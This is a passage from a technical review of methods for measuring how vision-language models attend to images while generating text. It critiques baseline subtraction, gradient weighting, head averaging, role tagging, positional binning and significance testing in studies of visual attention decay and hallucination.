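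In a second task, Gupta and colleagues have LLaVA-OneVision-7B compare a photograph with a caption that misstates where the objects are. They conclude from baseline-subtracted bars that the model attends predominantly to the text even while it describes the image. But the bars only show how far each chunk's share of attention is from its own average, so the raw shares are needed to tell whether the text predominates.

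Subtracting the average from a constant share of attention gives zero, even for a chunk that the model needs equally at every step. The first marker's near-zero line therefore does not show that the marker has little impact on generation, though they also interpret it that way. The blocking test did show that the model can do without the marker.

Subtracting the baseline also doesn't remove dilution. In the equal-weight example, the image's average share over a 700-token response is about 0.59. Its baseline-subtracted attention starts at +0.26 and ends at -0.17, as if the model had switched from the picture to text halfway through. The average also depends on the mix of steps. If most of the response is about the sum, most steps in the baseline have low attention to the image, and the spike at the name of the fruit looks taller than it would in a more balanced response. Publishing the subtracted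 means next to the plot, one number per chunk, lets readers restore the original levels.

### Attention within the image

None of these measures tells whether the model attended to the right part of the picture. For that, the researcher needs a mask that marks the relevant region, and can then compute the region ratio:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\text{attention to image tokens in the region}}{\text{attention to all image tokens}}$$

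The softmax denominator cancels within each head here too, so added text has no direct effect on the region ratio. The ratio should be compared with the region's share of the image tokens. If the strawberry covers 90 of 600 image tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the picture has a region ratio of 0.15, and a value of 0.30 means twice the even share. Attention sinks in the background lower the ratio. The ratio also doesn't measure how much attention the image gets, so a head that puts only 1% of its attention on the photograph can have a region ratio of 0.9.

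*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, which it calls the Energy Pointing Game, to score heatmaps of any kind. Models classified photographs in which people had outlined the objects. For LLaVA-1.5, 16.0% of the raw attention map fell inside the outlines, compared with 27.8% of the map from the paper's own gradient-based method. These percentages can rank methods on the same photographs, but they aren't adjusted for the area the objects cover, so they can't show whether 16% is better than an even spread. Even a map that fits the outlines is only plausible, since the model could have used something outside them.

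### Weighting attention by gradients

To bring in an attention weight's effect on the output, researchers use the gradient of the logit, the score that the model gives a word before turning scores into probabilities. If $o_t$ is the logit of the word written at step $t$, the usual combination for head $h$ of layer $l$ and token $j$ is

$$A_t[l,h,t,j] \times \frac{\partial o_t}{\partial A_t[l,h,t,j]}$$

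Multiplying an attention weight by the gradient of the word's logit with respect to that weight estimates how far the logit would fall if the weight became zero while the others stayed the same. A sink with a weight of 0.35 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.0035, while an image token with a weight of 0.05 and a gradient of 2 scores 0.10. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and it treats the weights as independent, although in the model they have to sum to one. A negative product would indicate evidence against the word, though many methods discard negative values.

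Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, go further. They object to conclusions based on raw weights from individual layers, because the layers mix information between tokens. They use relevancy maps, which carry each token's contribution forward from layer to layer. In the standard procedure, every token starts with a relevance of one to itself and zero to the rest. Each layer then applies

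$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average over heads of the positive products above. If a token of the question absorbed information about the strawberry in layer 5, and the current token attended to it in layer 20, some of the credit goes back to the image.

Fazli and colleagues define relative image relevancy as the summed relevance of all image tokens to the current token, divided by the summed relevance of all tokens. They asked InstructBLIP to describe photographs and used lists of objects that were and weren't in them to separate truthful tokens from hallucinated ones. Relative image relevancy was markedly and statistically significantly lower for hallucinated tokens.

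Position may explain part of that difference. In the same data, relative image relevancy declined as the response grew, and the hallucinated tokens appeared later. Hallucinated tokens would therefore score lower even if they drew on the image as much as truthful ones at any given position. Comparing the two kinds at matching positions would show how much of the gap remains. Relevancy maps don't protect against dilution, because the denominator of relative image relevancy includes the generated text.

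Relevancy maps can also be concentrated on a few image tokens. When Fazli and colleagues asked InstructBLIP to describe a black canvas, less than 10% of the image tokens received more than half of the image's relevancy. They regard this as over-reliance on a few tokens and a cause of hallucination. Kang and colleagues, working with other models, hid the image tokens that received excessive attention and found that those tokens contributed almost nothing. The two groups may be describing different tokens, since a relevancy map already accounts for a token's effect on the output and an attention map does not. For the models that Kang and colleagues tested, hiding the tokens gives more direct evidence of their effect. A black canvas also has no relevant region, so it is unclear how relevancy should be distributed across it.

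Bousselham and colleagues use the gradient without the attention weight. At each layer, they apply the model's final output step to the hidden state to get an early version of the word's logit, then take the gradient of that logit with respect to the layer's attention weights. A head's weight in the heatmap is its largest gradient on any image token minus its largest gradient on any text token, or zero if the difference is negative.

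They rescale each word's heatmap to run from 0 to 1, so heatmaps from different steps can't show whether the image mattered more at one than at another. A second quantity can:

$$\delta_t = \max\!\left(0,\; \max_{l,h} S_{\text{img}} - \max_{l,h} S_{\text{text}}\right)$$

Here $S_{\text{img}}$ and $S_{\text{text}}$ are the largest gradients on image and text tokens in each head, so $\delta_t$ compares the strongest sensitivity to the image with the strongest sensitivity to text at that step. Weighting words by $\delta_t$ raised the ratio of signal on object names to signal on filler words from 9.2 to 89.3. The test used templated sentences that joined object names with stock phrases such as "as well as a", which made it easier than a test on a model's own prose would be. Because $\delta_t$ is zero whenever text has the stronger gradient, it can't distinguish a word that depends slightly less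 on the image than on text from a word that doesn't depend on the image at all.

Gradients don't reliably improve on raw attention. Bousselham and colleagues replaced the pixels that each method ranked highest with an average colour and measured how uncertain the model became about the correct text. On ImageNet photographs, a higher score means that the method had found pixels that mattered more:

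| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | BakLLaVA | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 2.17 | 11.47 | 0.45 |
| Attention × gradient | 1.94 | 12.60 | 0.65 |
| CheferCAM | 2.06 | 11.15 | 6.20 |
| DEX-AR | 2.31 | 18.10 | 0.71 |

CheferCAM comes from the researchers who devised relevancy maps. On LLaVA-1.5, raw attention did better than every method except DEX-AR, including four not shown in the table. The experiment scored where in the picture each method points, but did not measure how well it tracks the image's importance from one step to the next.

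### Averaging over layers and heads, or selecting some

Averaging over every layer and head can hide a small group of heads that attend mostly to the image. Suppose 4 of a model's 784 heads give the image 0.90 of their attention at the word "strawberry" and the others give it 0.05. The average is 0.054. If those four heads then drop to 0.05, the average falls by only 0.004.

Taking the maximum over heads answers a different question, which is whether any head still attends to the image:

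$$\max_{l,h} \sum_{j \in \text{image}} A_t[l,h,t,j]$$

An informal exchange on Hugging Face's forum, *Validating Attention Map Visualization for Visual Fading in LLaVA-1.5*, shows the use of it. A user had averaged the heads of layer 27, found almost no attention from text to the image, and suspected that deep layers ignore the picture. A reply pointed out that the average could be drowning out a few visual heads and recommended checking the maximum as well. (The user's code processed only the prompt, so neither version would show what happens during generation.)

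The maximum also has faults. It depends on a single head, possibly a different one at each step, and the largest of 784 fluctuating numbers tends to be high whatever the model is doing. The maxima for different chunks don't add up to one. In the two-head example used earlier to define the attention share, they are 0.40 for the first marker, 0.50 for the image, 0.20 for the sum and 0.30 for the answer so far, which add up to 1.40. And if the head with the highest value is attending to a visual sink, the maximum for the image is high even though that head is contributing almost nothing.

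Gupta and colleagues checked whether their averages hid disagreement between layers. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they divided the layers into early, middle and late groups and repeated the Fruit-Math analysis for each. The late layers, and sometimes the middle ones, had the sharpest spikes at the fruit's name and the number, while the early layers were much flatter. But at the fruit's name, each group gave the image more attention than that group did on average. The average across all layers therefore showed the correct direction of change but understated its size in the late layers.

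This supports averaging over layers when the question is when a change happens. It supports averaging over heads less strongly, because each group combined all the heads in its layers, so heads that move in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The check also covered only two models on one task with short answers. Agreement about direction is less certain in long responses, where dilution affects heads differently.

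Chuang and colleagues avoided choosing among heads by giving a linear classifier the lookback ratios of all 1,024 heads in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, averaged over the tokens of a passage. The classifier could then learn that a high ratio suggests faithful text in one head and hallucination in another, a difference that is lost when the heads are averaged together. After training on question answering, it ranked a faithful passage in a summary above a hallucinated one 85.3% of the time, about as well as a classifier that used the model's hidden states. With fixed windows of eight tokens, which may mix faithful and hallucinated text, the figure fell to 66.1%. The method needs labelled examples, and it outputs a prediction of hallucination rather than a description of where attention went.

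One compromise is to measure only selected heads. Kang and colleagues drop any head that gives the image less than 0.2 of its attention, then keep those whose visual non-sink ratio exceeds 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the type of task, so there is no single set of visual heads. They also select heads separately for each text token. This suits their purpose, which is to change the model's attention, but in a plot over steps the line can move because different heads were selected, even if no head has changed much. A study of change over time should choose its heads once and use them for the whole response.

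A study that reports selected attention heads should choose them on different data from the data it measures them on. If a researcher picks the heads whose attention to the image rose most at the fruit's name, the same data will necessarily show that rise, even though part of it is due to chance. If the researcher selects heads on half of the photographs and measures them on the other half, the selection no longer guarantees a rise. Reporting the average over all heads alongside the selected ones shows how much of the pattern depends on the selection.

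## Averaging over a dataset by the role of each token

A recording of one response can't show whether its attention pattern is typical, and the same step can produce different kinds of words in different responses. Step 6 produced "strawberry" in one of the earlier examples and "answer" in the shorter one about a pineapple, so an average over step 6 would mix a word that depends on the photograph with one that the model could copy from the instruction.

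*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* compares responses by token index and keeps only the indices that at least 20% of the samples reach. Comparing by index is reasonable for a slow trend over hundreds of tokens, but it would blur a peak that lasts one or two steps. Gupta and colleagues instead group tokens by their role in the response.

### Tagging the tokens

Gupta and colleagues instruct the models to name the fruit in one sentence and give the number in a second. Models don't always follow this format exactly, so Google's Gemini model receives each finished response as a list of tokens and tags every token with its role. Gemini gets neither the image nor the attention weights, so it can't fit the tags to the pattern the researchers hope to find. The researchers then average the baseline-subtracted attention within each tag.

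The table below applies their tag definitions to the strawberry and pineapple answers. The tokens are real but the image shares are invented. (The two answers also come from different models, which a real analysis would average separately.)

| Role tag | Strawberry answer, 19 steps | Mean image share | Pineapple answer, 15 steps | Mean image share | Average minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
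| Start | "The" | 0.24 | "The" | 0.26 | +0.050 |
| Fruit introduction | "fruit in the image is" | 0.22 | "fruit is" | 0.25 | +0.035 |
| Fruit name | "strawberry" | 0.36 | "pineapple" | 0.34 | +0.150 |
| Handoff | full stop | 0.32 | full stop | 0.30 | +0.110 |
| Sum introduction | "The answer to the math puzzle is", space | 0.17 | "The answer is", space | 0.19 | -0.020 |
| Sum's answer | "1", "2" | 0.12 | "1", "0", ".", "0", "0" | 0.15 | -0.065 |
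| End | end-of-text marker | 0.14 | end-of-text marker | 0.13 | -0.065 |

The mean image share over all 34 steps is 0.20. The last column shows the average of the two responses' shares minus this mean, and the fruit name stands out at +0.15. Averaging by step number would give two lower peaks of about +0.08, at steps 3 and 6, because each fruit name would be averaged with an ordinary word from the other response.

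The table averages within each response first, so both responses count equally. Pooling the tokens instead would change the average share for the sum's answer from 0.135 to 0.141, because five of the seven tokens in that role come from "10.00". The difference is small here, but it could be large if a few long responses supplied most of the tokens for a role.

A tag describes an output token, so the attention for the handoff comes from the row for "strawberry". Image attention can therefore stay high at the handoff.

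### Three tasks and four models

Fruit-Math has 938 photographs of 11 kinds of fruit, each with an unrelated written sum. It has 180 photographs of strawberries but only 11 of mangoes. Strawberries, apples and grapefruit make up just over half of the set, so a peak that occurred only for those three would still be visible in the overall average.

In the second task, VSR, mentioned earlier, a caption misstates where the objects are. In one example, the caption says a person is outside a boat, but the photograph shows the person sitting inside it. The model has to state both relations in one sentence. The role tags distinguish the objects and the relation in the photograph from those in the caption. Both halves of the answer concern the same objects, so the model can easily carry information from one half into the other.

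The third task adapts ChartQA, an existing set of questions about charts. The model answers two questions about the same chart in a single response. Unlike in Fruit-Math, it needs the image for both answers.

The four models are LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion. The two families are related. The model names on PyPI show that LLaVA-OneVision uses Qwen2 as its language model, and Qwen2.5-VL uses Qwen2's successor. A pattern that appears in all four models may therefore come from Qwen rather than from multimodal models in general.

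### What the averages show

In Fruit-Math, attention to the image peaks at the fruit name and attention to the sum peaks at its answer. Attention to the instruction rises at the start of the response and again around the handoff, when the model has to determine the next step. All four models follow this pattern, though the smallest one varies more and has only a low peak for the sum. Attention to earlier output increases throughout, partly because of dilution.

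The model had always named the fruit first, so the fruit's early position might have produced the peak in attention to the image. Gupta and colleagues tested this by asking LLaVA-OneVision-7B to solve the sum first and name the fruit second. Attention to the sum now peaked first, at its answer, and attention to the image peaked later, at the fruit name. A general tendency to attend to images early in a response can't explain this reversal.

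Reversing the order also supports the idea that the input token accounts for the high attention at the end-of-text marker. When the last input is a fruit's name rather than a number, the high attention at that step goes to the image.

In the charts, attention to the image peaks at the first answer and again at the second. It therefore doesn't have to decline steadily as a response grows, since it can recover when the next part of the task needs the image. But these responses are short and include a planned second question, so they don't rule out a steady decline over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

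The models differ more on the conflicting captions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attends most to the image when it states the relation in the photograph, and most to the caption when it states the caption's relation. LLaVA-OneVision-7B lacks the image peak. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got both relations right 50.7% of the time and LLaVA-OneVision-7B only 21.3%, and Gupta and colleagues argue that the attention patterns explain the gap. Two models are too few to establish this, especially since they also differ in training and in whether the image comes before or after the caption. Their boosting experiment is better evidence, because raising attention to the right chunk at the right step improved accuracy.

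Gupta and colleagues also ran a version without images on Qwen2-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-OneVision-7B. They replaced the photograph with a short news-style passage about one of nine sports. Gemini wrote the passages without naming the sport. For example, one passage describes LeBron James scoring a last-second layup, and the model has to infer that the sport is basketball. Qwen2-7B had to solve a sum and then name the sport.

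It showed the same pattern. Attention to the sum peaked at its answer, attention to the passage peaked at the sport's name, and attention to the instruction rose at the handoff. Switching between parts of the context at the right moment therefore doesn't require images. Gupta and colleagues think that multimodal models probably inherit this ability from the language model they are built on, which is plausible, though the experiment didn't follow a model through multimodal training. (Their printed prompt puts the sport passage under the label "Math" and the sum under "Sport". This is probably a slip in the appendix, but anyone repeating the experiment should check.)

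### How large the differences are

Gupta and colleagues report how much a chunk's attention differs between two roles. Subtracting the baseline removes the same number from both roles, so it doesn't change the difference. A difference of 0.061 therefore means 6.1 percentage points of a step's total attention.

| Comparison | Chunk | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
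|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit name minus fruit introduction | Image | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Sum's answer minus sum introduction | Sum | 0.009 | 0.130 | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| Handoff minus fruit name | Instruction | – | 0.044 | – | 0.012 |
| First chart answer minus its introduction | Image | – | 0.106 | – | 0.085 |
| First chart answer minus its introduction | Questions | – | 0.019 | – | 0.003 |

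The dashes appear in the original without explanation. They could mean that a difference was not significant or that nobody tested it.

The image result is fairly consistent, at 0.030 to 0.063 in all four models. The result for the sum varies much more, with the smallest model's difference less than a tenth of LLaVA-OneVision-7B's. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this low peak may reflect the small model's trouble with maths, as it solved only about 4% of the sums. However, LLaVA-OneVision-7B solved 3.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-3B 3.7%, with peaks more than ten times as high, so the height of the peak is evidently a poor indicator of whether a model can do the sum.

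Attention to the instruction could be higher at the handoff than at the fruit name simply because the peak in image attention lowered it at the fruit name. The fruit introduction or the sum introduction would have been a better point of comparison. The blocking experiment is more convincing, because models that couldn't attend to the instruction at the handoff almost never went on to answer the sum.

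The image comparison has a similar weakness. Most words in the fruit introduction also appear in the instruction, so the difference could partly reflect whether words are new or copied. Comparing the fruit name with the sum's answer would be more informative, since the model has to work out both but needs the photograph for only one.

### What the significance tests add

Gupta and colleagues tested the differences with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two group means by its estimated standard error:

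$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's mean, $s^2$ its variance and $n$ its number of observations. They report that every difference in the table is significant at p < 0.05, but don't give the $t$ values or the sample sizes.

Welch's test lets the two groups have different variances, but it assumes that all observations are independent. Tokens from one response are not, because they share a photograph, a prompt and the words generated so far. Biologists have the same problem when they take several microscope images of one sample and count each as a separate sample. Kulkarni, Wang and Bertozzi (2022), in *Analyzing nested experimental designs*, warn that ignoring such groups can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test where many questions concern the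 same passage, the standard error that accounted for this grouping was about three times as large as the one that ignored it.

With role tags, the error can go in either direction. Suppose there are 100 responses, each with five introduction tokens and one fruit-name token. Some photographs attract more attention than others throughout the response, which adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.06. Individual steps vary around that level with a standard deviation of 0.04. Each token then has a variance of 0.0036 + 0.0016 = 0.0052, and a test that treats all tokens as independent uses a standard error of

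$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0052}{500} + \frac{0.0052}{100}} \approx 0.0079$$

But the level of the photograph cancels out when the researcher compares the fruit name with the introduction to the same response. The correct standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0016 + 0.0016/5}{100}} \approx 0.0044$$

so the test is too cautious. Now suppose that the variation of 0.06 is common to the introduction tokens of a response but unrelated to the attention at its fruit name. The correct standard error becomes 0.0095, and the same test is overconfident.

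Working with whole responses solves both problems. For each response, the researcher subtracts the mean image share in the introduction from the mean share at the fruit name, which gives one difference per response. The researcher then randomly draws the same number of responses from the original set, with replacement, and averages their differences. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages gives a 95% confidence interval.

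*Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* calls this a cluster bootstrap and distinguishes it from a hierarchical bootstrap, which also redraws the observations inside each group. Redrawing tokens makes little sense here because many responses have only one fruit-name token. If several responses use the same sum, it is safer to draw them as one group.

Miller says the bootstrap is unnecessary for a simple average over many independent items. If each response gives one difference, the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of responses. The bootstrap is more useful for medians or for ratios between chunks. The library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups and can also correct for testing many comparisons at once. It is designed for evaluation scores, but the same reasoning applies to attention.

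Even a correct p-value does not show how large a difference is. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* illustrates this with two groups whose means are 10 and 12, both with a standard deviation of 5. The p-value is 0.65 with three observations in each group and 0.000001 with 300. In the chart task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives the questions 0.003 more attention at the first answer than in its introduction. This difference and the 0.085 difference for the image are both statistically significant, but a third of a percentage point seems too small to matter.

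Image attention very likely rises at the fruit name, since all four models show the rise and the peak moves when the order changes. How much the rise varies between responses is less clear. An average of 0.061 could come from a similar rise in every response or from a rise of 0.61 in a tenth of them. Reporting the proportion of responses in which the fruit name gets more image attention than the introduction would help distinguish these cases.

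### Errors in the tags

If Gemini tags a token with the wrong role, that token's attention goes into the wrong average. Random mistakes mostly shrink the differences between roles. Suppose the true difference in average attention between fruit-name and introduction tokens is 0.061, but a tenth of the tokens tagged as fruit names are really introduction tokens. The measured difference is then about 0.055.

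Systematic mistakes can do more harm, and some tokens don't fit the definitions well. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes "is an apple", the definitions put "an" in the introduction because it comes before the fruit's name. Yet the model needs some information about the fruit to choose "an" over "a". Any image attention at that step raises the average for the introduction and makes the fruit name stand out less. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the smallest image difference of the four models, but one example can't show that articles are the reason.

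The handoff's boundary is also unclear, since it could end with the full stop or include the first word of the next sentence. Gupta and colleagues describe instruction attention as rising at the handoff or right after it. In the prompt for the text-only task, they split the role into its first token and the rest. Doing the same for every task would make the timing clearer.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, examined how often researchers reach wrong conclusions when they run statistics on labels from a language model. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the strongest models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. Mistakes were less common for large effects. The risk also varied by task, from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some judgments of ideology. Finding the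 fruit's name in a sentence is much easier than judging ideology, so the risk for Fruit-Math is probably near or below the low end of that range. It may be higher for the spatial task, where a phrase such as "sitting inside" has to be split into roles.

The obvious safeguard is to have a person tag a random sample of responses and publish Gemini's error rate for each role. Tokens could also be tagged with simple rules, since in Fruit-Math the fruit's name usually lies between the first "is" and the next full stop. If the peak is about as high with the rule-based tags as with Gemini's, Gemini's mistakes are unlikely to matter.

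### Responses without a fixed format

Most ordinary responses don't follow the pattern of announcing an answer, giving it and moving on to the next task, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that free-form responses remain unexplored. For descriptions of pictures, parts of speech are one possible set of roles. *Looking to Learn* (2025) describes a small model with a gate that mixed text-only information with combined image and text information at each token. Averaged over 1,034 tokens, the gate gave more weight to the combined information for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and more to the text-only information for conjunctions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation. A researcher could average attention shares in the same way, although a gate value isn't an attention share.

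This approach predates multimodal language models. *Knowing When to Look* (2016) found that a captioning model attended to the image more for words such as "cat", "yellow" and "three". "Phone" was an exception, for which the model relied less on the image because "cell" had already made the word easy to predict. Nouns with the same role can therefore differ in how much they depend on the image.

*Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators* (2018) also found that sensitivity to the image peaks at nouns, using gradients rather than attention. It compared captions of equal length, where parts of speech often fall in the same positions. Sensitivity declined towards the end of the caption, even where nouns were more common. Averaging all nouns would hide that decline, so a study of long descriptions should compare roles at similar positions.

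Long reasoning may need roles for whole sentences instead of single tokens. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used a language model to sort the sentences of text-only reasoning into eight categories, including planning, recalling facts, calculating and checking. A multimodal version could add a category for describing the image. These categories would be harder to tell apart than token roles such as fruit and number, and the language model's labeling errors would matter more.

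### Which responses the averages describe

Not every response contains every role. LLaVA-OneVision-7B named a fruit in 93.8% of its responses but gave an answer to the sum in only 83.9%. The average for the sum's answer therefore leaves out some responses that are included in the average for the fruit name, so a comparison of the two should use only responses that contain both.

The average for the sum's answer also comes almost entirely from wrong answers. The model got 3.8% of the 938 sums right, or about 36, which is too few for a precise comparison of attention in right and wrong answers. Fruit names are more suitable because the same model got about 65% of them right, which gives roughly 610 right answers and 330 wrong ones. Averaging those two groups separately would show whether the peak in attention to the image is lower when the model names the wrong fruit.

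## Averaging over a dataset by position in the response

When a model describes a photograph or reasons at length about a diagram, its words often have no fixed roles to average over, so researchers can average by token position instead. They plot the image's average share of attention at each position across the responses. Much of the evidence for visual attention decay comes from plots like this. Position can mean either the fraction of the response completed or the number of tokens written so far, and the two can give different curves from the same recordings.

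### Lining up by fraction

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *IKOD*, used the fraction. They asked eight open models to describe 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which people have labelled the objects, and capped each description at 512 tokens. At each step they averaged the image's attention share over all layers and heads, and then they divided every response into 20 bins of equal length. Token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens falls into bin

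$$b = \lceil 20\,t/T \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Token 100 of a 200-token description lands in bin 10, and so does token 20 of a 40-token description.

Every response of at least 20 tokens contributes to every bin, so the set of responses stays the same across the plot. The strawberry answer has only 19 steps and would leave one bin empty. However, a single bin mixes steps with very different amounts of dilution, because the same bin can contain token 100 of one response, with 99 generated tokens before it, and token 20 of another, with only 19.

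LLaVA-1.5's descriptions averaged 84 words and Qwen3-VL's averaged 324, so one bin covers about 4 words for LLaVA-1.5 and 16 for Qwen3-VL. Some of Qwen3-VL's descriptions probably also reached the cap, in which case the last bin contains the middle of an unfinished description instead of its ending.

### Lining up by token index

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* averages across responses at each token index, so token 100 of one response is averaged only with token 100 of the others. It covers eight models, from 2 to 38 billion parameters, on four sets of visual reasoning questions. The paper pads shorter responses with blanks and leaves the blanks out of the averages. It includes an index only if at least 20% of the responses reach it, so the curves for different models can end at different points.

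Averaging by position compares responses after the same amount of generated text, but the sample shrinks as shorter responses end. In an invented set of 100 responses, the image's attention share stays constant within each response. Fifty responses have 100 tokens and a share of 0.24, thirty have 300 tokens and a share of 0.18, and twenty have 600 tokens and a share of 0.12.

| Token index | Responses left | Average image share |
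|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 0.198 |
| 101–300 | 50 | 0.156 |
| 301–600 | 20 | 0.120 |

The average falls by 39% although no response attends less to its image at the end than at the beginning. The fall comes from survivorship bias, because the late part of the curve includes only the responses that lasted that long. The 20% rule doesn't prevent this, since exactly 20% of the responses reach token 600. The rule is meant to limit noise in the averages.

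The pattern in the example is plausible because a long written question reduces the image's share of attention from the first step and may also call for a longer answer. If the long responses instead had the higher image shares, the same procedure would hide a real decline or even make it look like a rise.

Lining up the same 100 responses by fraction gives a flat line at 0.198. A researcher who wants to keep the token index can avoid the error by picking a length, say 300 tokens, and plotting the first 300 tokens of only those responses that reach it. In the example, this leaves 50 responses and gives a flat line at 0.156. That line leaves out shorter responses, so it makes sense to repeat the plot for several lengths. At the very least, a plot by token index should show how many responses remain at each index.

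### How bins flatten short peaks

Suppose the image's share of attention is 0.20 except for two tokens, where it jumps to 0.36. With 20 bins, a 100-token response has 5 tokens in each bin, and the bin that contains the peak averages 0.264. That bin has 10 tokens and averages 0.232 in a 200-token response, and has 25 tokens and averages 0.213 in a 500-token response. The peak is 0.16 above the baseline in all three responses, but in the longest one the bin's average is only 0.013 above it.

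Averaging over responses flattens the peak further, because the peak seldom falls in the same bin in every response. If a quarter of the 200-token responses have their peak in bin 10, the average for that bin rises by only 0.008. Averaging by token index instead of by bin doesn't solve this, since the peaks still occur at different indices. Averaging by position should therefore produce a smooth curve whether or not the curves for individual responses are smooth.

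Bin width also affects how large a slow decline appears. Comparing the first and last twentieths of a response usually shows a bigger drop than comparing its two halves, because each half averages over more of the decline.

### How far the image's share falls

In the *IKOD* experiment, the image's share fell between the first bin and the last in all eight models. It fell by 26% in InstructBLIP and by between 53% (InternVL3) and 80% (LLaVA-OneVision) in the other seven. Unlike the others, InstructBLIP condenses each photograph into just 32 tokens before the language model receives it.

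Yang and colleagues also report averages for early and late steps, where late means the second half of the description. The table gives these averages as percentages of total attention, along with the shares at grounded mentions (objects that are in the photograph) and hallucinated ones. The fall is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Early steps | Late steps | Fall | Grounded mentions | Hallucinated mentions | Hallucinated mentions in second half |
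|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 11.1 | 6.5 | 41% | 13.5 | 11.6 | 75.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 9.1 | 5.9 | 35% | 11.0 | 9.5 | 42.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 12.7 | 7.6 | 40% | 15.6 | 12.4 | 43.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 13.2 | 8.3 | 37% | 14.7 | 12.5 | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4 | 7.6 | 33% | 13.5 | 11.7 | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9.8 | 7.8 | 20% | 12.6 | 10.3 | 60.4% |
| InternVL3 | 16.5 | 13.3 | 19% | 18.6 | 16.8 | 56.7% |
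| InstructBLIP | 59.1 | 53.3 | 10% | 60.7 | 57.5 | 72.7% |

LLaVA-OneVision's attention to the image falls by 80% when measured with the narrow bins and by 40% with the wide ones. Neither number is wrong, but "attention to the image drops by 80%" means little unless the reader knows which parts of the response are being compared. The first twentieth of a description has hardly any generated text to compete with the image for attention, so measuring from there makes the drop larger.

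The models can also rank differently by relative and absolute fall. InstructBLIP has the smallest relative fall in the table but the largest absolute fall, at 5.8 percentage points. In the second half of the description, it still gives more than half of its attention to its 32 image tokens, so I would hesitate to say that it stops attending to the image.

Yang and colleagues found that attention to the image was lower in the last 20% of tokens than in the first 20% for 91.1% to 99.5% of all combinations of layer and head, depending on the model. These percentages include even small declines, so they measure how widespread the decline is, not how large. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, which would produce this pattern. But their argument holds the query fixed, and a plot by position can't show how much of the decline comes from changes in the query. *Look at Where You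 Think* attributes most but not all of the decline to the added text.

The *IKOD* curves don't show the early rise that comes before the decline in long reasoning. The difference in tasks may explain this, but binning could also hide the rise, since a rise over the first ten tokens of a 200-token description would fit inside the first bin.

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* repeated its analysis with the maximum over all layers and heads, which also declined. This is evidence against the idea that a few heads keep attending to the image while the average falls. The paper also found higher maxima in larger models and suggests that these models rely more on visual evidence. This inference is weak because larger models generally have more heads to take the maximum over.

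Some evidence for a decline comes from the text of the response rather than from attention weights. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided written reasoning into ten segments of equal length and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model questioned its reading of the image ("Let me double-check the image") or its own argument. Doubts about the image became rarer from start to finish, while doubts about the argument peaked in the middle. Dilution can't directly affect these counts. But they support the attention curves only loosely, because a model can attend to an image without mentioning it, or say it is rechecking the image when it isn't.

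### Which part of the image, and which layers

A fall in the image's share of attention would matter less if the remaining attention went to the relevant part of the image. In *v1*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked whether it did in TVC-7B, a model trained for long visual reasoning. The model had to write a caption that picks out one marked region of a photograph. At each step, they divided the mean attention per image token inside the region by the mean over the whole image, in layers 2, 14 and 27. A value of 1 means that the region gets attention in proportion to its size.

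In layers 14 and 27, tokens inside the region at first received more attention than the average image token, but by the middle of the caption the ratio had settled near 0.8, so they received less. At that ratio, a strawberry covering 90 of 600 image tokens would get 12% of the attention to the image, compared with 15% if attention were spread evenly. Like the region ratio, this ratio isn't directly affected by dilution.

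Chung and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the model loses focus on what matters, but it could also arise without a loss of focus. A caption that singles out one object often has to mention what is next to it, and the words for the neighbour should draw attention outside the region. Attention sinks in the background would also push the ratio below 1. The result comes from one model on one task with fairly short captions, so the value may not be the same for long reasoning.

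The decline varies by layer. In Qwen3-VL, attention to the image was concentrated in the intermediate layers and stayed weak in the last ones throughout the response. Yang and colleagues report the strongest declines in the middle-to-deep layers, where their models initially attended most to the image. An average over all layers therefore combines layers whose attention to the image drops a lot with layers where it was low from the start.

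In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of nearly identical pictures and asked for the differences. In Qwen2.5-VL's shallow layers, the system prompt took most of the attention, and the image's share then fell steadily over the course of the reasoning. They conclude that the system prompt suppresses visual information before the model has fully processed it.

The steady fall agrees with the other studies, but the conclusion about the system prompt needs more support. Qwen2.5-VL's system turn includes the first marker, which is an attention sink. If the marker receives most of the "system prompt" attention, the model may not be losing any visual information. Measuring the marker as a separate chunk would show how much of that attention it receives.

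### Where hallucinated mentions fall

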